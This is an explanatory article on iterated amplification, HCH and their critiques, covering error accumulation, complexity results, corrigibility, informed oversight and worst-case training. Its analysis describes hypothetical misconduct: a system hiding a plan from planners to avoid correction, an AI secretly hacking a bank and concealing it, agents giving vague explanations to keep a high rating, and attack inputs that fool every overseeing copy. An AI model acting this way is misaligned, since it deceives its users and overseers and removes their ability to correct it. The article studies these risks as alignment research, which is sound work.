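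None of this refutes the hypothesis. A task may seem impossible to divide because nobody has needed to divide it, and people can also ask their assistants how best to divide it. But the hypothesis is very general, and a single important task that can't be divided could be enough to make an amplified system less useful than its competitors.

### How errors accumulate

Even if H can divide a problem perfectly, the people or models answering the pieces will sometimes be wrong. Suppose H splits a question into ten subquestions, and each of those into ten more, for three levels below the original question. Including the original question, there are 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 steps. If each step is 99% reliable, errors are independent, and every step has to be right, the chance of a correct final answer is 0.99^1,111, or about 0.001%.

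Most of the loss in accuracy comes from the last level of subquestions. With one level, there are 11 steps and the answer is right about 90% of the time, but adding a second level brings the total to 111 steps and lowers the accuracy to about 33%.

Distillation doesn't avoid this problem, because X learns the wrong answers along with the right ones and adds some mistakes of its own.

One remedy is to try each step three times and take the majority answer. If each try has an error rate *a*, at least two out of three independent tries are wrong with probability

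*a*³ + 3*a*²(1 − *a*).

For an error rate of 1%, this is about 0.03%, and the chance that all 1,111 steps are right rises to about 72%. John von Neumann used the same idea to build reliable computers out of unreliable parts. Schulman explains that von Neumann also had to allow for mistakes in the parts that took the majority. If those parts fail at least one time in six, the method can't produce reliable computation.

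| What happens at each step | Error rate per step | Chance that all 1,111 steps are right |
|---|---|---|
| One try | 1% | 0.001% |
| Majority of three independent tries | 0.03% | 72% |
| Majority of five independent tries | 0.001% | 99% |
| Majority of three, but whoever takes the majority gets it wrong once in 1,000 times | 0.13% | 24% |
| Majority of three, but a tenth of the errors are ones that every copy makes | 0.12% | 25% |

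In the last row, copies of X all fail together on one question in 1,000, so even an unlimited number of tries would raise the chance of success only to about 33%. Voting therefore works well against mistakes that other copies wouldn't repeat, but a fairly small number of shared mistakes can undo most of the benefit.

The calculation overstates the difficulty of many real problems, because they don't require every step to be exactly right. Suppose the cost of a tram line is the sum of 100 equal items, and each estimate is typically wrong by 20%. If the errors are independent, they will mostly cancel, and the total will typically be wrong by only 2%. But shared errors don't cancel. If every estimate is 20% too low because the comparable projects all left out the same expense, the total will also be 20% too low.

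H can also catch some errors without voting. In the 2018 experiments, a short program played the part of H and returned a question mark when the answers from X were inconsistent or inconclusive. When finding the shortest path through a network, it compared two suggestions for the next point and checked that each was connected to the starting point. Such checks are possible when someone who sees only a small part of the problem can recognize a wrong answer, but that person would probably not notice that an estimate of passenger numbers was 20% too high.

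### Reliability amplification

In October 2016, Christiano proposed reliability amplification, a way to deal with accumulating errors. He was especially worried about agents that stop trying to help. In his simplified model, each agent is aligned with probability 1 − ε and works against its operator with probability ε. If a decision needs ten agents and any one of them can ruin it, the chance of a bad decision is about 10ε. After a few rounds of amplification, even a very small chance of failure could become large.

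His remedy is to create three agents for each decision. They discuss it, each proposes an action, and each votes for every proposal it approves of. The group picks at random among the proposals with the most votes. If ε is 1%, the chance that two or three agents are hostile is only about 0.03%, so the main danger is a single hostile agent, which occurs about 3% of the time. If the two aligned agents couldn't tell a good proposal from a bad one, the group would pick the hostile agent's proposal a third of the time, and the overall failure rate would still be about 1%. The rate would fall to about 0.5% if they recognised and outvoted the hostile proposal half the time, and to about 0.03% if they always did.

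Combining judgements is harder than taking a majority in a computer, because there may be many good answers. In Christiano's example, there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and each agent picks one at random. Three agents will almost never agree, so counting identical answers doesn't help. If they also can't recognise each other's answers as good, no procedure can reduce the error rate below 1%. The discussion is meant to help them settle on one answer they all understand.

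Agreement becomes more important when a group has to make a series of decisions. Suppose each agent has its own plan for a tram line, and the group chooses the first step of one plan. If only the agent that proposed that plan understands the rest of it, the others can't take over when that agent fails. The group needs a shared plan that any agent could continue.

The agents also have to be about equally capable. A hostile agent much more intelligent than the other two might persuade them of almost anything, or steer them towards whichever of their own proposals has a flaw they can't see. Discussion also takes time that the agents could spend on the problem, so the group may be less capable than a single agent working alone.

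Developers would therefore have to alternate between steps that increase capability and steps that increase reliability, and hope that the reliability steps remove more errors than the capability steps add. Suppose each increase in capability makes failures ten times as common and voting works as well as it can. An error rate of ε first becomes 10ε, and the vote then reduces it to about 3 × (10ε)² = 300ε². This is an improvement only if ε is below about one in 300. The two steps together would reduce a starting error rate of 0.1% to about 0.03%, but would raise a starting rate of 1% to about 3%.

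The requirement is stricter if each vote halves the error rate. It takes between three and four such votes to offset a tenfold increase in the error rate, so each increase in capability must be more than three times as large as the loss from one vote. Christiano thought it quite plausible that some method would meet such a condition but said it was "definitely not a sure thing".

Training X by reward might need less of this. If the judge gives a disastrous action a reward of 1 in 1% of cases and 0 otherwise, the action's average reward is only 0.01, so X should learn to avoid it. But X has to learn this very accurately, because even a small remaining chance of a disastrous action could grow when many copies of X work together.

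This all assumes that failures are independent. If an unusual question makes every copy hostile, or misleads them all in the same way, there is no aligned majority and voting makes failure *more* likely. Christiano called this separate problem security amplification, and hoped to solve it by showing each copy so little information that hardly any input could cause such a failure. That makes it even more important that people can divide hard problems into very small pieces. Christiano thought that if reliability amplification didn't work well, cascading failures could prevent anyone from building a powerful aligned agent out of weak ones.

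## What does the process approach in the limit?

Each round of iterated amplification adds a layer of helpers. After the first round, the model X imitates a person working alone. After the second, it imitates a person who can consult copies of the first-round model, and so on. If X learned perfectly and training never stopped, it would answer like a person with endless layers of helpers. Christiano calls this limit HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". Iterated amplification has no written objective, so HCH is the closest description of what the training should produce.

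### Hugh and his machine

Christiano defined the idea in *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), first posted in January 2016. In his thought experiment, a man called Hugh has a question-answering machine. The machine answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. When Hugh asks it something, he is in effect consulting a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end.

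In the comments, Richard_Kennaway asked how the process could ever finish. If Hugh handles a question by asking the machine, his copy will do the same, and nobody will do any work. Vaniver agreed that this strategy fails but described one that succeeds. Hugh answers a question himself if he can, and otherwise splits it into smaller ones. To prove a conjecture, for example, he might find three lemmas that would be enough and ask the machine to prove each one. The copy who receives the first lemma might need three simpler ones, and the next copy might see a proof of one of these at once. The copies then pass their proofs back up to Hugh. A copy who gets stuck can report that, and each question can include a list of the questions that led to it, so that the copies can avoid asking one of them again.

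Kennaway still doubted that Hugh gained much, because he would only get the answer he could have reached alone, but faster. That may be true of a Hugh with unlimited time and a perfect memory. But if a proof would take a thousand years, a Hugh with a human lifespan would never finish it alone.

### Three million years of work

The commenter cousin_it found it hard to judge HCH without limits on its resources, and asked what it could do if each person had one day, could ask ten questions and belonged to a tree with ten levels. The tree grows quickly:

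| Levels | People | Total working time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 day |
| 3 | 111 | 111 days |
| 6 | 111,111 | about 300 years |
| 10 | 1,111,111,111 | about 3 million years |

Nine-tenths of the people are on the bottom level, where they have to answer without help.

Christiano guessed that the full tree could roughly "go from no calculus to general relativity", at least if its members could refer to long documents without copying them out. He added that this depends on the person and is hard to know, and that most people are less optimistic. cousin_it replied that a day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus, and asked what people at each level of the tree would spend their day doing. The question is fair, and the size of the tree does not remove the difficulty Christiano raised in 2016 with his textbook example.

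Each round of training adds one level, so after ten rounds of perfect training X would give the same answers as the ten-level tree. Nobody would have to employ a billion people, because the human expert would only have to answer enough questions in each round for X to learn from.

### Versions that someone could build

Real training isn't perfect, so Christiano also defined versions of HCH around the tools that developers might actually have:

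- HCHᴾ uses a prediction algorithm P. Its answer is P's prediction of what a person would say after consulting HCHᴾ.
- Max-HCHᴬ uses a reinforcement learning algorithm A. Its answer is whatever A produces when it tries to get a high score from a person who can consult max-HCHᴬ.
- A third version uses a market, whose participants predict what a person would say after consulting the market.

Imitative amplification corresponds to HCHᴾ, and approval-based amplification to max-HCHᴬ. HCHᴾ differs from P's prediction of the ideal HCH. HCHᴾ only requires P to predict a real person with a real tool, so developers can watch that person and correct P. To predict the ideal, P would have to guess what an endless tree of people would say, and nobody could show it a correct example. An earlier version of *Humans consulting HCH* draws the same contrast for reinforcement learning. Christiano thought an AI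 that maximised the score the ideal HCH would give was much more likely to act well than max-HCHᴬ, but developers can't train one by conventional methods because they can't find out that score.

These versions can't be more capable than the algorithm inside them, and may be less so. Christiano's intuition was that max-HCHᴬ could probably match its learning algorithm and that the other two probably couldn't match theirs. He also thought that a cautious person, who refuses to act on anything they don't understand, makes the system less capable but more likely to serve their interests. He left open whether a prudent person could have both capability and safety.

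In the ideal, the machine replies instantly, so a whole subtree can finish its work without using any of Hugh's time, but real helpers take time to reply. In *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, Ought considers pausing the clock while a person waits for a reply, but this gives them extra time to think, which breaks the time limit the project is meant to test. Ought prefers to pause the clock and also hand the task to a new worker after each reply. The new worker has only the written notes, so anything the previous worker understood but didn't write down is lost.

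### Weak and strong HCH

The version described so far is weak HCH, in which Hugh and his copies exchange only short messages and each copy disappears after answering. Ought describes two things that strong HCH adds.

One difference between weak and strong HCH is that strong HCH allows lasting dialogue. Suppose Hugh asks a copy what a tram line would cost, and later learns that one of the stops has to move. In weak HCH, he has to explain everything to a new copy. In strong HCH, the first answer comes with a reference to the copy who gave it, so Hugh can ask that copy what the move would change. He can also pass the reference to someone else, who can then question the same copy.

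The other is pointers, labels that stand for a piece of text. Nobody can read a list of a million items in 15 minutes, so in weak HCH no one could receive the task of sorting it. With pointers, Hugh can receive the list as a label, look at a few items and hand labels for the two halves to two copies of himself. A pointer can also lead to text that contains further pointers, so a short message can give access to a whole library.

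Both additions make it easier to use existing work, but they don't guarantee that a person who opens a small part of a long document will know which part matters.

### More than one solution

Christiano's definition of HCH is circular, since the machine's answers and Hugh's depend on each other. His earlier essay, *Implementing our considered judgment*, formalized this circularity. Let J be the machine, and let *R*^J be the answers that a person gives after a few days of work with J's help. The machine fits the definition if J = *R*^J, meaning that further reflection with its help would leave its answers unchanged. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one such J exists if the machine can randomize its answers, but there may be many.

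| What Hugh does with a question | Machines that fit the definition |
|---|---|
| Answers it alone, or from smaller questions that end in ones he answers alone | Exactly one |
| Asks the machine the same question and repeats its answer | Any machine at all |
| Asks the machine the same yes-or-no question and says the opposite | Only one that says "yes" half the time |

Few people would repeat an answer blindly, but there is a tempting reason to ask the same question again. Suppose Hugh wants the best transit plan. He has a one-in-a-million chance of thinking of it himself, and would always recognise it. So he makes his own attempt, asks the machine for the best plan and keeps whichever is better. If ε is his chance of finding the best plan and *p* is the chance that the machine gives it, the definition requires

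*p* = ε + (1 − ε)*p*.

The only solution is *p* = 1, so Hugh gets the best plan every time, as if he had searched for as long as necessary.

The same equation also holds for a terrible plan that Hugh would always prefer once he saw it. If any copy had even a tiny chance of thinking of that plan, the machine would give it every time. The definition performs a powerful search, which selects for whatever persuades Hugh. Real training would approach this result slowly. Even with perfect imitation in every round, a machine that started out useless would need a million rounds to reach a 63% chance of giving the plan. A real model might never learn to reproduce such a rare event.

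Christiano's extreme case is a "virus", an answer that makes anyone who reads it repeat it as their own answer to whatever question they are working on. A machine that always gave this answer would fit the definition. He thought this unlikely, since people can answer some questions without consulting the machine, and it isn't clear that any text could affect a reader this way. But he expected milder versions to become more plausible when people searched through huge numbers of options or asked questions in circles. cousin_it raised the same worry about HCH in 2018 and asked whether approximate methods would find the right solution. Christiano replied that if there is a bad solution, somebody has to rule it out, and that he wouldn't count on a method "magically finding the answer".

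One way to rule out extra solutions is to give every question a budget. Ought suggests giving the first person a fixed number of calls to divide among their subquestions. Someone with no calls left has to answer alone, so their answer depends only on them. Someone with one call left can rely only on answers from people with none, and so on up the tree. Every answer is therefore determined, and only one machine fits the definition.

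The drawback is that Hugh can no longer search forever by repeating his question. The unique answer may still be bad, because a persuasive mistake near the bottom of the tree can mislead everyone above it. Christiano mainly hoped that people could be extremely careful, for example by first asking whether reading an answer might mislead them. As with reliability amplification, these checks help only if they remove errors faster than they introduce them.

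### What such a tree could decide

Computer scientists classify problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them as they get longer. A method takes polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length, *n*. For a problem of length 100, a method that takes *n*³ steps needs a million, whereas one that takes 2^*n* steps needs about 10^30.

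In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) used complexity theory to compare ways of supervising an AI. They proposed debate, in which two models argue for different answers and a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. For the analysis, they replaced the person with an arbitrary polynomial-time program and allowed the models unlimited computing power. If both models play perfectly, debate can then settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues expected amplification to be about as powerful, because a tree of questions with polynomially many levels also reaches exactly PSPACE.

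In 2020, Hubinger extended the comparison in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*. His proof for weak HCH has the people simulate a computer, one step each. Each question contains everything in the computer's memory. Hugh carries out one step, writes down the new contents and asks the machine what the final result will be from there. His copy does the next step in the same way. The copy who reaches the end returns the result, and the others pass it back to Hugh. This works as long as the memory contents fit into a question.

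Within days, Hubinger found a better strategy, which he published in *Weak HCH accesses EXP*. Hugh asks what one memory cell contains after a given number of steps and works this out from a few answers about the step before, so nobody has to write out the whole memory. Even if the computation takes 2^100 steps, the number of any step has at most 31 digits and fits into a question. This result doesn't contradict the one from Irving and colleagues, because Hubinger's tree can have exponentially many levels and theirs has only polynomially many.

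| Method | Problems it can settle if the model is perfect |
|---|---|
| Imitating a person who works alone | P: solvable in polynomial time |
| Debate | PSPACE: solvable with polynomial memory |
| Imitative amplification with weak HCH | EXP: solvable in exponential time |
| Approval-based amplification | EXP |
| Imitative amplification with strong HCH | R: solvable by any computer that eventually stops, with no limit on time or memory |

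Approval-based amplification can match imitation because Hugh can work out his own answer with the machine's help and score the model by how close its answer is to his. Strong HCH reaches the largest complexity class shown because pointers let Hugh carry out a step on a memory of any size while looking at only one cell. Hubinger proved only that each method reaches at least the class shown for it, so some methods may be more powerful.

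These results answer one objection to amplification by showing that a supervisor's limited ability doesn't by itself limit what the supervised model can learn to do. But the proofs assume abilities that no real model has. If each round of training adds one level, a tree with 2^100 levels needs 2^100 rounds, all perfect. In the comments on Hubinger's first post, a critic argued that physical machines can't solve problems outside P, so nobody can build the perfect models that the proofs describe, and safety arguments based on those models don't apply to real ones. Someone replied that, although real models won't be perfect, it is still useful to know what perfect ones would do.

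Polynomial-time programs are also a poor description of people. The same reply pointed out that a person can solve small versions of problems that become very hard as they grow, but can't multiply a trillion numbers together, which counts as easy. The proofs also assume that Hugh follows a mechanical rule without mistakes. Irving and colleagues call their results "analogies only". They note that people often reason with concepts they can't make formal, and that it is unclear how well debate can combine many lines of evidence when they can't simply be added up. For example, the question of whether a tram line treats outlying districts fairly doesn't belong to any complexity class until somebody turns it into a problem with a definite answer, and Hugh needs the most help with that step.

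### Is HCH a person's considered judgement?

Christiano called HCH the best way he knew to specify "a human's enlightened judgment" precisely, though he said it had plenty of problems. He had sought such a definition for some years. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "indirect normativity" for defining a goal through a process that would work out what is valuable, instead of listing the valuable things. *Indirect decision theory* gives a one-line version, in which the value of a possible world is how good Christiano would judge it to be "after an idealized process of reflection". Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, had tried to make a goal of this kind exact. He didn't consider the resulting goal an adequate solution to controlling AI, but believed it was the first precise goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible results if an AI pursued it without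 restrictions.

HCH also defines good answers through a process of reflection, but it can start with a more modest question. Hugh can ask the machine what to do next without having to assign a value to every possible world. If the answer depends on a fact that nobody in the tree knows, such as the exact weight of Mars, a sensible reply is to go and measure it.

HCH also avoids part of the problem with inferring goals from behaviour. The complete table of a person's behaviour in the easy goal inference problem doesn't by itself reveal their values, but it would be enough to calculate HCH, because the machine's answers are just more observations for the person to react to. With that table and unlimited computing power, someone could work out HCH's answer to any question, given a fixed budget of calls, but they would still have to judge whether the answer was good.

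Supporters often describe HCH as a substitute for one person thinking for a very long time. For example, someone choosing where to live could spend years visiting every neighbourhood in a hundred cities. With enough copies of that person, one could instead check the safety of a single neighbourhood, another could check its prices, and others could combine the reports and compare neighbourhoods in pairs until one was left.

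Critics reply that HCH is more like an endless bureaucracy, because nobody in it ever thinks for long. The house-hunter's task is easy to divide, but a person who spends ten years on a harder subject may notice that their early questions were confused and develop a sense of what matters that is hard to pass on in writing. Defenders answer that the comparison was never meant literally, and that a large team of non-experts only needs to do as well as an expert. But that claim is about capability, and doesn't show that the team would reach the same conclusions as Hugh himself.

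Hugh's own conclusions may not be the right standard anyway. Nobody knows what a person would be like after thinking for 10,000 years, or whether we would trust them. HCH has an advantage here, since each worker remains an ordinary person on an ordinary day. But a copy of Hugh inside the tree has far more resources than Hugh does. Someone who never manipulates people might behave differently with a trillion dollars, and so might someone with a billion assistants.

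*Implementing our considered judgment* describes a test in which a four-year-old uses the machine to answer a question about political economy. The answer would probably be no better than the child's first reaction, because a four-year-old wouldn't think to ask how to approach the question. Adults might also not be clever enough to use HCH well, which a wiser being would see as a fault in us rather than in the process. Christiano thought there was a good chance that adults had crossed a threshold beyond which a person with enough help can work out whatever else they need. His best evidence was from simple domains like chess, where a child would play terribly even with the machine, but an adult could probably play perfectly by having copies examine every move.

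*Epistemology of HCH* distinguishes three uses of HCH: as a definition of enlightened judgement, as a system that might be aligned if anyone could build it, and as a model of computation. The chess example and the complexity results support the third. In chess, the rules determine who has won, so anyone who knows the result can tell whether the tree played well. HCH would give an equally definite answer about a transit plan or an economic policy, but people would have to evaluate that answer with the same limited judgement that HCH was supposed to improve.

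## Does the trained system stay aligned as it becomes more capable?

Training would approach HCH only if X learned perfectly, and no real model does. Christiano's reason for expecting X to stay aligned along the way is an argument by induction, the method mathematicians use to prove that something is true of every whole number. They prove it for the first number, and then prove that if it is true of one number it is also true of the next. Applied to iterated amplification, the argument runs as follows:

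1. The human expert, H, is aligned. The first useful version of X imitates H on easy questions, so it is aligned too.
2. Amplification preserves alignment. If X is aligned, so is H working with several copies of X.
3. Distillation preserves alignment. If the amplified system is aligned, so is the new X that learns from it.
4. X is therefore aligned after every round, however capable it becomes.

The amplified system supplies the answers that X learns from. Because it is more capable than X, it can also watch for signs that X is going wrong. If developers could train a powerful aligned model without such a supervisor, they could skip amplification.

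An early X knows too little to have learned H's values, so the induction has to preserve something simpler, which Christiano calls corrigibility. A corrigible assistant is honest, volunteers useful information, follows instructions and leaves its user in control. If X stays corrigible as it becomes more capable, it can later find out what its user values because it is trying to help.

One critic objected that alignment matters most in extreme situations, which the early rounds can't test. Christiano replied that X will certainly make mistakes in unfamiliar situations but only has to remain corrigible in them. He thought corrigibility was probably a coherent idea and easy enough to learn, though he was far from certain.

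### Can aligned parts make an unaligned whole?

Yudkowsky's 2018 critique begins with amplification. Christiano had once told him that a large group of helpers might consist of people who each live for a single day and pass on the phone numbers of other helpers, without anyone having any idea of the overall picture. Yudkowsky named this the "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after John Searle's thought experiment about a man who knows no Chinese but sits in a room and follows written rules for answering Chinese messages, so well that people outside think he understands them. Searle argued that there is no understanding in the room. Yudkowsky instead took the example to show that the room as a whole can understand Chinese, but that if it orders a meal, the man's own taste in food doesn't affect the order.

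On this view, a person's good intentions only affect things the person understands. If many kind people each carry out one step of a computer program, the result is whatever the program computes. Letting them refuse a step doesn't help, because they can't tell which steps to refuse.

Yudkowsky's test case was whether a group of helpers could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that uses information about the curvature of the loss. Each helper starts the day knowing arithmetic, can understand algebra by the evening, and then disappears. He could not see how they would invent the method unless they were blindly running a program much smarter than themselves, in which case none of them could tell whether the group was using it for good or evil. Christiano's example of the textbook on general relativity also raised doubt about whether a group could do the work.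 Yudkowsky's example adds that even if the group succeeds, its members' values may have no influence on what it does.

He also worried that nothing outside the group would correct it, the way the results of finished games correct AlphaZero. If the helpers' thinking stops improving, further rounds won't make it any better, and nobody will notice. Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He didn't think this was a strong objection, because he expected people, even in short sessions, to eventually converge on good enough answers.

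Christiano also accepted that combining aligned agents doesn't guarantee an aligned system. He argued that "unalignment isn't a thing that magically happens" but comes from particular kinds of optimisation, such as a search for whatever a judge will approve. He hoped to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimisation internally, combine them in a way that adds none, and repeat.

Yudkowsky expected that if a group much smarter than its members searched for ways to win their approval, it would find ways to manipulate them. Christiano agreed that this would put them "back to square one". He thought their real disagreement was over whether a group can become more capable without such a search, and proposed settling it with experiments on simple tasks.

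A harmful search can also start by accident. Christiano's *Universality and security amplification*, which proposes a way to protect amplified systems from attack, gives an example with two innocent-looking subquestions. H asks one copy what the user wants, then asks another what behaviour would be best according to those values. Suppose the user is a city, and the first copy reports that its residents want shorter journeys. The second copy looks for the plan that shortens journeys most. If planners would reject that plan, the best behaviour by this standard may include hiding it from them. The combined system would then resist correction, even though neither copy aimed to cause harm.

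In the discussion of this example, Christiano suggested asking what to do *given* that this is the current best guess about the user's values. An assistant that treats its estimate as a guess has a reason to check with the user. He also wanted every copy to notice when a plan includes a step such as preventing people from stopping it. But he admitted that he didn't know exactly what H should do to be corrigible, and that ordinary good sense would not be enough. H would need to know which kinds of optimisation cause trouble, and he expected that working that out would require theoretical progress.

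Yudkowsky's objection therefore doesn't refute the induction, but it shows that the claim about amplification must also assume that the group becomes more capable without any harmful optimisation. Nobody has yet defined harmful optimisation precisely enough for H to avoid it reliably.

### Attacks that fool every copy

Voting, as in reliability amplification, can't protect a group against a message that misleads every copy in the same way, such as a clever argument for sabotaging the work. Christiano calls such a message an attack, and security amplification is meant to make a group harder to attack than any of its members.

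He hoped to split questions so finely that no copy sees enough of an attack for it to work. To make this more exact, he imagines drawing questions at random by some fixed method. If µ(*Q*) is the chance of drawing question *Q*, the complexity of the question is

*k*(*Q*) = −log µ(*Q*).

A question that comes up once in 1,024 draws has a complexity of 10 bits, using base-2 logarithms. Suppose the simplest attack on a person has complexity *k*ᴬ. If the group can split every question at least that complex into simpler ones until every piece is less complex than *k*ᴬ, no individual ever receives an attack. An attack on the whole group would have to be more complex than *k*ᴬ, and an attack on a group made up of such groups would have to be more complex still.

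Splitting tends to make questions simpler by this measure, because different questions share subquestions. "What did a comparable tram line cost?" could come up while answering questions about budgets, rival designs or a past scandal. Half the time, Christiano's random method picks a question and then one of its *N* subquestions. If *M* equally likely questions lead to the same subquestion, that subquestion is at least *M*/(2*N*) times as likely to come up as any one of those questions. With 16 subquestions per question, a subquestion is simpler than the questions that lead to it if there are more than 32 of them. If there are 1,024, it is at least 5 bits simpler.

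Christiano was sure that this was not the right definition of complexity and expected someone to find a better one, but it let him estimate how much testing would be needed. Ten people who each write a question every 30 seconds can try about two million a year. He guessed that people deliberately looking for attacks would find them between ten and a thousand times as often as by chance, so a team could do the equivalent of testing 100 million random questions. He felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ random questions would contain no attack on a careful person, and fairly unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰. These numbers correspond to complexities of about 27 and 100 bits, and he didn't know where between them attacks would start to appear.

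Keeping the questions this simple makes H what Christiano calls an "impoverished overseer", who can respond only to about the billion most common questions. Whatever else H knows or can do is lost unless the group can rebuild it from those responses.

### Does helpfulness survive being cut up?

Wei Dai illustrated the loss with translation. A fluent speaker of French who reads "Elle a mangé l'avocat" knows at once that she ate the avocado. A helper who sees only the word *avocat* and a dictionary can't tell whether it means "avocado" or "lawyer". The speaker's knowledge, like other skills that people can't explain, doesn't divide into rules for single words. Christiano accepted that translation would get worse, and that after enough splitting the system might know no French and have to consult outside sources.

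Wei Dai then argued that corrigibility may depend on the same kind of knowledge. To help someone, you form a picture of them from what you know about them and about people in general. You use it to work out what their request means and to find an action that fulfils the request, respects their morals and keeps them in control. People do most of this without knowing how. If H can look at only a small piece of a request at a time, the resulting assistant may take everything literally and miss ambiguity in a sentence.

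For example, a user asks an AI to make them some money, and it secretly hacks into a bank because it doesn't know the user would object. Christiano classified this as a mistake, not a failure of corrigibility. It would be a failure of corrigibility if the AI hid the theft *because* it expected the user to stop it. He thought a competent system would avoid such an obvious error, and that a corrigible one could survive some mistakes because its user could correct them.

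This distinction helps only if the system understands what correction and control involve, and Wei Dai doubted that a system that splits its work into many small parts would. Christiano suggested that, if it didn't, it could learn from books and from people outside the system. Wei Dai answered that ordinary machine learning could do this as well, so it was unclear what amplification would add. Consulting people also brings back the original problem, because the system could manipulate them in a long exchange and might not learn what it needs to know in a short one.

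Critics saw a dilemma in how large a piece of work to give H. Large pieces leave the system open to attack, while small ones may make it less capable than rivals that don't split their work. Christiano replied that he was trying to match particular techniques, mainly reinforcement learning, and that learning from human translators was a separate problem. This is consistent with his aim of finding an aligned counterpart to each technique, but it guarantees less than readers might expect from "competitive", because a company that wants the best translator will use human translations even if learning from them is a separate problem.

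In 2018, Christiano paid prizes for the best criticisms of his approach, including $5,000 for Wei Dai's argument and $3,000 for an objection to security amplification by the commenter eric_langlois. Ought's thought experiment about 15-minute helpers suggests that people who follow simple rules on small pieces of text can together run any computer program. An attacker might therefore write an input that acts as a program for the *group*, even though no piece of it would trouble any individual. Hackers do something similar in "return-oriented programming". When they can't add their own code to a program, they can often still make it do what they want by running fragments of its existing code in a new order.

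The objection doesn't prove that such an input exists for every group. A person with pen and paper can run any program, but doesn't treat every letter they receive as a program to run. Still, eric_langlois suspected that any group useful enough to answer general questions would be vulnerable, because computer systems can often run arbitrary programs even when nobody intended it. William Saunders added that showing each helper less of the input may also make it harder for the group to recognise a malicious one. Christiano came to think that splitting the input in this way could not work on its own, although he still found the basic approach plausible.

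### The X-and-only-X problem

Even if an amplified system is perfectly aligned, training has to preserve that alignment in the next model. Yudkowsky's main worry about training in general is what he calls the X-and-only-X problem, where X is some property that is easy to check. Suppose a developer wants a program that solves Rubik's Cubes. They can run each candidate on thousands of cubes, count the moves and train an AI to write programs that do well. But the best-scoring program might also manipulate the computer's memory chips so that they transmit mobile phone signals. Checking that a program does nothing else of consequence is much harder than checking that it solves cubes.

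Exact imitation would avoid this problem, because if a model does what a trustworthy person would have done, its outputs contain hidden tricks only if that person would have put them there. Yudkowsky considered exact imitation the central interesting idea in Christiano's work, and a real alternative to maximising an approval score.

He doubted that anyone could get an imitation close enough, and he pointed out that "close" can mean different things:

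| How the copy differs from the person | Does the protection survive? |
|---|---|
| It is exactly like the person, but slightly less intelligent | Probably |
| Its outputs are numerically close to the person's | Not for long against a clever adversary |
| People can't tell it from the person | No, because it may do anything that people can't detect |

Training makes a model's outputs match a person's on the training data, but the loss does not ensure that the remaining differences are the harmless kind in the top row.

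Exact imitation is also difficult. Yudkowsky argued that it would be harder to copy the style of the nineteenth-century Go player Shūsaku well enough to fool scholars than to beat him. A person is far more intelligent than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pen and paper. To imitate people perfectly, an AI would need all their abilities as well as its own, so it would probably be more intelligent than any of them. Developers would then need a powerful and possibly dangerous AI before they could begin the procedure meant to make powerful AI safe.

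One proposal, which Yudkowsky attributed to earlier conversations with Christiano, was to train a million predictors in the hope that at least one was honest. The developers would compare the predictions with what people did and discard any predictors whose predictions didn't match. Yudkowsky objected that this could require a million times as much computation. Christiano answered that it had been only one possible approach, that there might be ways to reduce the computation, and that he had since become pessimistic about the approach. He agreed that a millionfold slowdown was unacceptable, and thought that even a tenfold one would be "almost totally doomed".

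Christiano also agreed that he couldn't rely on perfect imitation. He needed X to be a flawed copy that makes plenty of mistakes, none of which come from pursuing a harmful goal. To get one, he proposed informed oversight and training for worst-case behaviour. He wrote that if Yudkowsky convinced him that either was impossible, he would be largely convinced that he was doomed.

### Informed oversight

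In the podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (AXRP, 2022), Ziegler credits Christiano with splitting alignment into two main problems. One is that people often can't tell whether an action was good, so they can't give a useful training signal. Informed oversight addresses this problem. The other is avoiding catastrophe.

An overseer is informed if it can find out everything X knows about whether a proposed action is good. Suppose X recommends buying trams from the cheapest supplier but has worked out that the trams' brakes fail in frost. If the overseer looks only at the price, it will approve, and training will make such recommendations more likely. Even a more capable overseer may not think of the brakes, so it needs some access to X's reasoning as well as the ability to follow it.

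Amplification is meant to make the overseer able to oversee X, because the overseer consists of H and several copies of an earlier X. Christiano suggested giving the overseer access to X's reasoning by training a second model to explain X's decisions. This model would share X's internal parameters so that it could use whatever X had computed.

The explanations have to be honest, and rewarding them doesn't guarantee that. Saunders's *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* examines a version in which an agent chooses both an action and an explanation. Its reward is the overseer's rating of the action plus a measure of how informative the explanation is. This fails when a good explanation would lower the rating. Suppose the overseer rates the tram purchase 9 when the agent gives a vague explanation worth 1 point. A full explanation is worth 4 points, but it mentions the brakes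 and cuts the rating to 3. The agent therefore gets 10 points for the vague explanation and 7 for the full one.

If the developers tripled the weight on explanations, honesty would win by 15 points to 12. But the agent would also prefer a mediocre plan that it could explain fully (rated 5, total 17) to an excellent one that it could explain only in part (rated 9, total 12). No single weight is likely to suit every decision.

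If X only imitates the amplified system's answers, its training signal doesn't depend on persuading anyone. But the overseer still has to know why X gives those answers. An X that copies the overseer because it wants to help will look the same during training as one that copies it while waiting for an opportunity to act differently.

The overseer may also have weaknesses that X can exploit. FAR AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that such exploitation is more likely when the main system trains directly on a helper's output, because training then rewards successful exploits. It adds that in iterated amplification, developers might be able to make the optimisation explicitly avoid inputs that could fool the helper. This argument favours training X to imitate rather than to seek approval, as long as H doesn't search too hard for good answers.

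### Training for the worst case

Ordinary training lowers the average loss, so a model can do very well on average and still behave terribly on rare inputs. Christiano described worst-case performance as one of the most likely reasons aligning prosaic AI might be impossible. He was mainly concerned with malign failures, in which a model uses its intelligence to do something harmful, and less with failures in which it is merely confused. An overseer more capable than the model would probably recognise a malign failure, but it is hard to find the inputs that cause one.

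Adversarial training uses another model, or a team of people, to look for such inputs, and then trains X to behave well on them. But some failures may take far too long to find. Christiano considered a case in which finding the *N*th failure takes 2^*N* seconds. A year of searching would find 24 failures, and a thousand years would find only ten more. X will eventually face real-world situations that no search could have covered.

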